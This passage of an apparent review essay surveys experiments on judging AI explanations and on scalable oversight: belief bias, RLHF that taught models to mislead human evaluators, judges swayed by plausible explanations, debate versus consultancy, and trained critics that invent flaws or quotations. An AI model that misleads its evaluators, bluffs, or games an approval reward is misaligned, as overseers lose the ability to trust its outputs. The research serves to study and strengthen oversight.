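An explanation may make judges more likely to accept any answer, which raises both of these rates, or it may help them tell right answers from wrong ones, which widens the gap between the rates. Only the second effect makes an endorsement better evidence. Researchers who show people only wrong answers, or only ask how convincing an explanation is, can't tell the two effects apart.

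### Belief bias

People show belief bias, judging an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, even when no AI is involved. Suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. Nearly everybody believes that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow, because the premises could still be true if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

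In classic experiments published in 1983, the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard told people to accept a conclusion only if it followed from the premises. Participants accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, they accepted 71% and 10%. People paid some attention to logic, but they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

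Later experiments reproduced the pattern, but psychologists still disagree about its cause. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that a believable conclusion mainly makes people more willing to accept an argument. Others think that people also reason harder when they dislike a conclusion. Either way, a judge who already thinks the merger sounds harmless is likely to accept a bad argument for it.

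Belief bias may account for few of the mistakes people make about an AI's answers. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, attributed only 3–5% of such mistakes to it. In one case, the system was asked where in the body the longest bone is found, and people accepted the answer "femur", which names the bone instead of its location. However, participants had plenty of time, and González and colleagues note that people rely more on prior belief under pressure.

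### Rewarding a model for approval

A model that learns from fallible judges may learn to exploit their faults. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in ordinary training with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method of Christiano and colleagues, a value model (here called a reward model) supplies the rewards.

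They trained two small language models, each for a different task. The first read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), picked one of two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. The second wrote programs to solve coding problems. The answer key for the reading task came from people who had read the passages with no time limit. The key for the coding task was a set of about 34 tests per problem.

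The rewards imitated people's judgments, including their weaknesses. For the reading task, one reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and another from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. In a pilot study, programmers had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

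Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten student programmers judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after the training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
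|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training barely improved correctness on either task. The last column covers only questions that both the trained and untrained versions got wrong, so it compares the same questions before and after training.

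If correctness stayed the same, the rise in approved wrong outputs is half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in errors. Approving one more wrong output adds one approval and one error, while approving one more right output adds one approval and removes one error. In programming, the rise is about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the first reading reward, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points, while approved right answers fell by about 5. Those evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and did worse than chance.

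The evaluators' errors did not come from a lack of effort, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in every set-up, which rules out a few gullible people as the explanation. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved at the task and people missed its mistakes far less often, so the flawed reward was the likely cause.

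Before the training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and readers found their invented evidence more convincing. The training raised acceptance almost exclusively for wrong outputs, whereas selection in the calculation with five drafts raised it for right and wrong verdicts alike.

Both models were very small by 2026 standards, and the evaluators had only minutes, while a developer might take hours. But Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a model's outputs are also human judges and could easily mistake this kind of change for progress.

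A model can make a wrong answer more convincing without special training if someone asks it to defend that answer. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) had three commercial models argue for the second-best answers to 500 common-sense questions. Paid annotators rated how convincing each answer was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5's.

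The last two gains are small, and even the largest is smaller than the spread between the three starting ratings the annotators gave before seeing any explanation. Some of the "wrong" answers are also reasonable. One question asks what the government sometimes has too much of, and GPT-3.5 had to argue for "trouble". Since the annotators rated no right answers, the ratings cannot show whether explanations made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more inclined to agree with any answer.

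*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. If judges' endorsements of explanations followed the same pattern, an endorsement would be a reason to trust a verdict less.

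### More acceptance without better judgment

Marusich and colleagues recruited 320 people for their own experiment. Each participant saw a table of facts about a person and a prediction by GPT-4o, then decided whether the person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. One group saw only the prediction. Three other groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Everybody made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

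People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The difference was only marginal for mildly persuasive explanations, and extremely persuasive ones seem to have put some people off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as how often they followed right ones. GPT-4o saw only the table, which participants could also see, so its explanations could offer an interpretation but no new facts.

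The same thing happens to AI judges, which developers increasingly use to train and evaluate other models. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images, such as medical scans and charts. They kept the image, question and proposed answer the same and changed only the explanation. In the main set, 96 of the 180 proposed answers were wrong.

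Without an explanation, the judges accepted on average 77% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. With a short, plain justification, they accepted 87% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Step-by-step reasoning and arguments the researchers had designed to persuade had much the same effect.

The gap between the two rates fell from 19 points to 17, but gaps in percentage points shrink anyway when both rates approach 100%. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for separating people's ability to notice something from their readiness to report it, corrects for this. It measures ability as

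d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

where z converts a rate into a distance from 50% on a bell curve. The average rates give a d′ of about 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with the plain justification, which is hardly any change. Cai and colleagues calculated d′ for each judge separately and found no clear average change either. Readiness to accept, however, rose in 12 of the 14 judges.

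If these judges examined a value model whose verdicts are right 70% of the time, 76% of the verdicts they accepted would be right without explanations and 74% with them. Of the verdicts they rejected, 44% would be wrong without explanations and 50% with them. Explanations would therefore make acceptance slightly weaker evidence that a verdict is right and rejection slightly stronger evidence that it is wrong. In the experiment, the judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two points when they saw explanations, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice that they caught about 30% fewer wrong answers.

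The researchers added two controls to test whether any text would have this effect. Vacuous explanations, which sounded like explanations but contained nothing about the question, made the judges slightly less likely to accept an answer. Mismatched explanations, taken from a different question on a similar subject, made all 14 judges much less likely to accept an answer, and right answers were rejected 31 points more often. So the judges did respond to what an explanation was about, but they were apparently much worse at checking a relevant explanation against the image.

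Plausible explanations also changed some verdicts that the judges had given with confidence. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time once a plausible explanation came with it. With a vacuous explanation, it did so 10% of the time, which roughly indicates how often a judge changes its verdict for no good reason.

Knowing the answer did not fully protect judges from persuasive explanations. On 70 easy questions, the judges were right 93% of the time when they answered for themselves. They rejected 84% of wrong answers without an explanation, but only 77% when they saw a persuasive one. More capable models may be less susceptible. Rejections of wrong answers fell by an average of about 20 points for the open-source judges, most of which were fairly small models, and by 4–13 points for four of the six commercial ones. The other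 two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although explanations did mislead Luna on a second set of questions.

Instructions helped somewhat. Compared with judging with persuasive explanations alone, telling judges to decide conservatively raised rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and telling them to answer the question themselves first raised it by 13%. But the effects varied a lot between models: the conservative instruction raised one model's rejection rate by 23 points and lowered another's by one point.

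### Advisers who are always wrong

Judges who can't assess a single explanation might still learn which adviser deserves trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Depending on the student, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

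In the first experiment, the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of students adopted the assistant's answer if its first four answers had all been right, 80% if half had been right and 61% if all had been wrong. In the second experiment, the students never learned the correct answers, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. A third experiment, with 420 students, used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had seen the correct answers, 67% gave in to an assistant that had always been right and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Among students who hadn't seen them, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

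The evidence on whether true claims are easier to argue for is mixed. The first four conversations in the third experiment were about questions the students felt sure of. Students who never saw the correct answers came to agree with the assistant 81% of the time when it argued for a right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. Among other students, who saw only a message stating the assistant's answer, the figures were 25% and 32%. Conversation made students more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but it also helped them tell the two apart.

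On questions where the students felt unsure, this advantage disappeared. In the first experiment's final conversations, the assistant persuaded 76% of students when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. The difference isn't significant, but there was plainly no sign that correct answers were more persuasive. The students were right 51% of the time before these conversations and 47% afterwards. Anyone judging the merger is probably more like the unsure students.

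A fourth experiment compared human advisers with GPT-5 and again revealed the correct answers. On the last question, people advised by a human changed their minds 65% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 33% when the adviser argued for a falsehood. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%. GPT-5 appeared to be more persuasive, with a smaller gap between arguments for true and false answers, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

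These experiments are a hard test because the researchers explicitly allowed the assistant to give false information. They also involved conversations, whereas a judge of stated reasons may only read a text. Still, the students failed to notice a bad track record, and experience helped only when somebody supplied the correct answers. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that experience with a value model will teach people when to trust it.

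### Explanations that make checking cheap

Some explanations do improve people's judgment. In the experiment by González and colleagues, over 500 people decided whether to accept answers from a question-answering system that was right half the time. They gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. People who heard only the answer made the correct decision 57% of the time. Adding the system's confidence, adjusted to match how often it was actually right, raised this to 68%. Adding a sentence from the Wikipedia passage that the answer came from raised it to 76%. People who read the whole passage on a screen were correct 78% of the time.

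People accepted more right answers with any kind of evidence than with the confidence figure alone. They accepted 40% of wrong answers when they had only the confidence figure, 34% when they heard the sentence, and 30% when they read the passage. But those who listened to the whole passage did no better than those who got the confidence figure, and most of the listeners complained that it was too long. The researchers had also removed questions where the answer was right but the evidence didn't justify it, which may have made evidence look more useful than it is.

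González and colleagues suggest that evidence helped because it told people something new. They contrast their task with earlier ones, such as deciding whether a review is positive, where explanations pointed to words the reader could already see. In those experiments, explanations were no more useful than a confidence figure and made people accept more wrong predictions.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a more general account, in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit. Following the advice takes almost no effort, while working out the answer takes a lot. An explanation reduces overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong advice, if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. Five experiments with 731 people tested this on mazes, using advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance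 when the task was harder and checking took little effort by comparison, and the reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand.

Mazes suit this kind of explanation because, as with factoring, checking a solution takes much less effort than finding one. If an explanation doesn't make an answer easier to check, the judge still has to work out the original question and has an added reason to accept the answer.

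This helps explain why explanations failed elsewhere. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the trained model sometimes invented quotations, and readers had three minutes to search a long passage to catch one. As evidence, González and colleagues used real text that the system had copied from Wikipedia, so people only had to decide whether it supported the answer.

But an explanation can also make the wrong thing easy to check. About 60–65% of the remaining mistakes that González and colleagues analysed came from evidence that was plausible but irrelevant. For example, when asked who the patron saint of adoptive parents is, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua and gave as evidence that he was a Portuguese priest and friar. People accepted the answer even though the evidence, while true, didn't address the question.

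Cai and colleagues saw something similar when they drew a red box on the image around the object named in the proposed answer. Judges rejected 73% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58% when they saw a plain justification, and 50% when they also saw the box. The box made it easy to confirm that the object was there, but not that it was the object the question asked about. So an explanation has to make it easy to check the claim the answer depends on.

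### Questions without an answer key

Error rates from these experiments may not carry over to the merger, because arguments for true claims had an advantage only where the students already felt sure of the answer.

The company's records could make the claim about reversibility easy to check, much as the Wikipedia passages made the system's answers easy to check. A model could cite philosophers who believe that a person survives wherever their memories do, but like the red box, this would be easy to confirm and irrelevant.

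Feedback on other questions might not help either. Judges who saw the correct answers to a hundred of them would learn how much to trust the model on questions of that sort. If the model had learned ethics from different data than physics, they might trust it too much or too little on mergers.

An experimenter who doesn't know whether the merger is permissible could still learn something by showing one group of judges an argument that it is and another group an argument that it isn't. Suppose 80% of the first group and 60% of the second endorse the argument they read. If exactly one verdict is right, then at least 60% of one group endorsed an argument for the wrong verdict. But if the figures were 80% and 10%, the experimenter would not know whether the second group had recognized a bad argument or rejected a good one because they disliked its conclusion.

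## Experiments with one adviser or two opposing debaters

In consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used consultancy as a baseline for debate. The judge sees a question with two possible answers, and a random draw decides which one the adviser must defend, so the adviser is wrong about half the time and the judge doesn't know when. The judge can ask questions, with a small penalty for each extra round, and then says how likely each answer is to be correct.

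Someone who reads a value model's stated reasons is in much the same position. All the arguments come from one source and support one verdict, and nobody is assigned to disagree. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is generally in a consultancy. Jones and colleagues in effect ran consultancies too when they told an AI assistant which answer to defend in conversations with students.

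Consultancy differs from judging a value model's reasons in two ways. First, a value model argues for the verdict it reached, which may be right far more than half the time, whereas a consultant is assigned an answer at random and so defends a false one about half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of what training on human approval might produce. Second, the judge in a consultancy uses the argument to decide the question itself. None of the experiments below told judges to assess an argument without judging the answer.

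### Stories the judge hasn't read

These experiments need an answer key and a judge who can't work out the answer alone. Many use QuALITY, a collection of difficult questions about long texts. Only the advisers read the text, which imitates the gap in knowledge between a capable AI and a person.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a text to write one convincing argument for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong one. Seeing both arguments did not help other people, who hadn't read the whole text, choose more accurately. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a second round in which each side responded to the other, but judges still did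 about as well without the arguments as with them.

Michael and colleagues made the debates longer and recruited better debaters. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software verified as genuine, and the judge could comment after each round and decide when to stop.

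Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The experiment had no group of unaided judges, but in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right, so unaided judges would have been right about half the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy some months after the debates began and the mix of participants had changed by then.

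When the consultant defended a wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time. If half the consultancies were honest, judges must have accepted about 88% of right answers to reach 74% accuracy overall. If these rates applied to a value model whose verdicts are right 70% of the time, a verdict that a judge endorsed after a consultancy would be right about 84% of the time. After a debate, where the judge picks the true side 84% of the time, an endorsed verdict would be right about 92% of the time. Adding an opponent would thus halve the share of wrong verdicts among those endorsed, though judges would also reject slightly more right ones.

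Michael and colleagues read the cases that judges got wrong. In 52% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge never extracted the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes succeeded, but the judge had to suspect that something was missing and guess what to ask. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and can quote the missing passage. In 46% of the misjudged debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

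### More persuasive advisers

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. The models read a science-fiction story from QuALITY and argued for three rounds, in a transcript limited to 900 words. For each argument, a model wrote 16 drafts, and another model picked the one it expected the judge to find most convincing. Software marked every quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

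| Experiment | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers, human judges | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as adviser, human judges | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI advisers, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI advisers, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were, by changing the underlying model and the number of drafts, and measured the effect on AI judges. In consultancy, judges were right less often as advisers got better at winning approval, because arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suspect that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In debate, more persuasive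 debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the truth, and judges became more accurate.

The consultancy result resembles the earlier calculation with five drafts, in which selection gave every verdict a convincing argument, so endorsement no longer meant much. In debate, the opponent also chooses its best draft. The human experiments fit this pattern weakly. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled human advisers raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in Michael and colleagues' debates and lowered it from 80% to 74% in their consultancies, but neither change is statistically significant. GPT-4 lied so poorly that judges were more accurate when it defended a wrong answer than when it defended a right one.

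If this holds for value models, endorsement of their stated reasons will become weaker evidence as the models get better at arguing, even if their verdicts don't get worse.

Part of debate's advantage comes from the judge hearing a case for each answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes double consultancy, in which the judge reads two consultants who defend opposite answers but don't reply to each other. On easier questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. So rebuttal added almost nothing on the easier questions and accounted for about 4 of the 9 points gained on the harder ones. The results on persuasiveness were less clear-cut than Khan and colleagues'. In single-turn consultancies, judges were slightly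 more accurate with stronger consultants, though this could be chance.

All the positive results depend on quotations that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who hasn't read the story couldn't tell which debater to believe.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Some judges of the merger would have access to everything the model knows about it, including the company's records. Debate might help them less, since the debaters would have no hidden evidence to reveal.

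Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on several kinds of task, and compared debate with consultancy, which has a single adviser. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the text was hidden from the judge, and results were mixed when nothing was hidden. When the adviser chose which answer to defend, as a value model does, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

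In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether debate could produce better rewards for training, so the judge had to label a stronger model's answer as correct or incorrect. The tasks were programming problems, whose answers tests could check, and visual logic puzzles with known solutions. In their version of consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer. In their debates, a critic also read the answer and could agree or disagree with it. The judge saw the whole problem in both cases.

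They scored each judge by averaging its accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers, so that a judge who accepted everything would do badly. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models they tried and made no difference for the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 points in those three pairs, while rejecting right ones about as often as before.

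Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that the successful pairs met and the others didn't. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the share of correct judgments in which the judge had done its own checking fell from 67–82% in consultancy to 16–31% in debate, where the judge mostly summarised who had claimed what. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found, on the programming problems, that adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap.

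### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues list as a limitation that readers of an unfamiliar science-fiction story have no stake in the answer. This matters for the merger, because most people would react to it before hearing any argument.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose questions that many people would get wrong at first. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that the public knows little about. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Someone who thinks no such aircraft ever existed will probably choose the statement that the policy was about exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. About half the participants held the correct general belief about their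 subject, and the other half held the wrong one.

Claude Opus 4.5 played every adviser. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and the judge could see everything it wrote. The five experiments had 507 participants, most of whom chose a statement before the arguments and again afterwards. Among people who read a debate, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who talked to a consultant, the share didn't really change (51.3% before and 48.8% after), but they became more confident.

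The rise in debate is statistically significant, but the result isn't decisive. The percentages imply about 92 judges of debates and 80 of consultancies, and chance could easily produce a nine-point gap between the two final figures in groups of that size. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. And 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Debate evidently corrected more opinions than it spoiled, but a larger test is needed to show whether it works better than consultancy.

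In another of the five experiments, people read a debate and then answered a question about a different statement on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the statement they had judged beforehand. This suggests that they had changed their general belief, though the difference could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues then combined the judgments of several people who had read the same debate. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by each person's confidence was right 65.3% of the time. The individuals in these samples were already right about 61% of the time after the debate, so voting added little by itself. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Confidence was more useful, as people who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

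AI judges gained less. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Other models hardly changed. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to start from a true or a false general belief. Debate tended to reinforce the belief Claude Sonnet 4 started with. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with its accuracy rising from 50% to 60% across both kinds of belief combined. The instructions may be part of the problem, because they asked the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

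They suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge information the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew most of the relevant facts from their training, whereas the human judges did not. They also cite Kenton and colleagues' 2024 finding that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model, and tentatively suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. This is close to Irving and Askell's conjecture that debate works above some threshold of judging ability. But the gap in ability was presumably largest for the human judges, who benefited from debate, so ability alone doesn't explain the results.

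### Rhetoric that targets judges' biases

An opponent can correct a false claim, but may find it harder to undo the effect of a style that appeals to a bias. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this on detective puzzles with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote the speeches of one side, sometimes the truthful one and sometimes the other, to exploit one of four common biases in human judgment, without adding evidence from outside the story.

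Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit, with a bonus for a correct answer. The rewriting shifted choices towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four biases were similar, but none was statistically significant by itself. The rewriting could help either side, so it didn't favour falsehood as such, but it made winning a debate weaker evidence of being right.

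Two features of the design probably exaggerate the effect. Liu and colleagues first tested each rewritten debate on six language models and kept only the debates that moved at least one model towards the rewritten side and none away from it. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent pointed out the manipulation. Irving and colleagues' proposal relies on such replies, because it lets a debater win by exposing manipulation. However, an AI trained against human judges could find more effective rhetoric than a fixed set of rewrites.

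Some evidence suggests that exposing the rhetoric would help. About 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used it, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants who explained their choice by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. In both comparisons, the group that did better may simply have been more careful readers.

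Participants were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The experiment used only four stories and kept the same speaking order throughout each, so two of the stories may have been easier. Liu and colleagues didn't run any consultancies, so their results can't show whether rhetoric has less effect on people who read both sides than on people who read only one.

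### Written critiques and invented flaws

A single written critique is a form of opposition that takes fewer resources than a full debate. One model gives an answer, another criticises it in writing, and the judge reads both. Elasky and colleagues cite studies by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which critiques by language models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The critics also reported flaws that weren't there. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques, but that their own answers were harder to criticise.

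In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, one critique helped judges as much as a debate. On the three pairs of models where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. Invented flaws weren't a serious problem there, and the critics' mistakes were mostly approving wrong answers.

Critics behave differently when developers train them to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's approval as the reward. When the solver presented its solution unopposed, approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Wen and colleagues had found a similar gap between approval and correctness with human evaluators.

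Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding the critic whenever the judge rejected the solution. The judge kept roughly its initial accuracy for much longer, and the solver's accuracy remained near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, slightly above the 72.6% reached without a critic but below the 77.3% reached when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Staying near the peak matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

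In early trials, the critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. The researchers instructed critics to confirm correct solutions, and at first they often did, but by the end they rarely conceded because they were rewarded only for rejections. Some of their objections exposed real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about how the problem was worded. When the researchers weakened the judge further, critics frequently invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed them.

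Letting the solver reply made up for much of this. With the weakened judge, a critique and rebuttal kept judgments more accurate than a critique alone, although the solver also turned to emphatic and accusatory language. Rebuttals may therefore matter little when critics are mostly honest, as in Elasky and colleagues' tests, but a good deal when training has taught critics to bluff.

Kenton and colleagues also had the unopposed solver present its solution in short numbered steps. These were easier to follow but did not make up for the lack of a critic. They did worse than a free format, possibly because the required format distracted the model from the mathematics.

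### Opposition in the merger case

A judge who reads only the value model's three reasons for the merger, which don't mention that one customer has a young child, is like a judge whose consultant leaves out the decisive passage of a story. An opponent with access to the customers' files would have a strong reason to bring up the child. The judge could then check the fact in the records, much as the judges in the reading experiments could trust a certified quotation.

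An opposing debater can point out an omission only if it knows about it. In the reading experiments, the decisive evidence was always in the text, and both debaters had read it. A novel option may have a drawback that nobody has thought of, and two copies of one value model are likely to overlook the same one. Using different models might help. In Carro and colleagues' panels of seven AI judges, discussion improved accuracy when the judges were different models and tended to lower it when they were copies of one model. The researchers had also given the judges in the mixed panels different personal backgrounds.

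An opponent can also raise objections that nobody can check. For example, a critic might claim that merged people would lose all attachment to their families. No merger has ever taken place, so neither the model nor the judge can find a counterexample. Invented flaws are therefore a bigger danger here than in mathematics, where the judge could look for counterexamples. Requiring each side to label its claims as documented, predicted or a matter of principle might help, but the judge would still have to weigh the predictions and principles unaided. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments in subjective fields. Their 2026 experiments and those of Elasky and colleagues both leave open whether the benefits would carry over.

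The experiments also use questions whose meaning is settled in advance. Michael and colleagues scored judges on choosing the answer that the question's author had marked as correct. They note that outside the laboratory, an ambiguous question has to be interpreted in light of the asker's situation, aims and values, and a debater could win by persuading the judge to accept an interpretation that serves the judge badly.

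An experimenter could still test part of this without knowing whether the merger is permissible. They could write a file on the two customers that includes the child and several less important facts, and give it to the advisers but not to the judges. Some judges would talk to a consultant and others would read a debate. The experimenter could then check whether each judge had learned about the child. The test would cover only omissions that the experimenter had thought of.

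## Experiments on moral questions that have no answer key

Researchers can't check verdicts on moral questions that have no answer key, so they measure how people respond to a model's reasons. Some ask people to rate how good the reasons are. Others ask people for their own verdicts before and after reading the reasons. High ratings and changed verdicts show that the reasons affect people, but they don't show whether people reach better verdicts.

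### Ratings of a model's moral reasoning

Early studies adapted the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a human's. A machine might fail by giving noticeably better answers than people do, so Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version in which people judge whose answers are better.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those written by people. They chose ten acts. Some were harmful, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to buy drugs, and others only broke a social convention. Students in an introductory philosophy course had explained why each act was or wasn't wrong, and the researchers kept the best explanations. GPT-4 answered the same question in at most 600 characters. 286 American adults compared the two explanations for each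 act without knowing that a machine had written one. They answered ten questions about each pair, such as which explanation they agreed with more and which writer was more virtuous.

Participants rated GPT-4's answers above the human ones on almost every measure, including intelligence and trustworthiness. Once they knew that a machine had written one answer in each pair, they could identify it more often than chance would predict. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their higher quality.

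Comparing GPT-4's and students' explanations of why acts such as armed robbery are wrong comes close to judging the arguments alone, because nearly everyone already agrees with the verdict. But the comparison shows only that GPT-4 justified such verdicts better than students did, in slightly longer texts. People might rate its reasons differently if they disliked the verdict.

*The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) used 60 scenarios, ranging from when to buy a computer to whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. Thirty people and two versions of GPT-3.5 answered yes or no and gave a justification. Another 230 people each rated about 45 of these responses, guessing whether a human or an AI had written each one and saying whether they agreed with the answer and with the justification.

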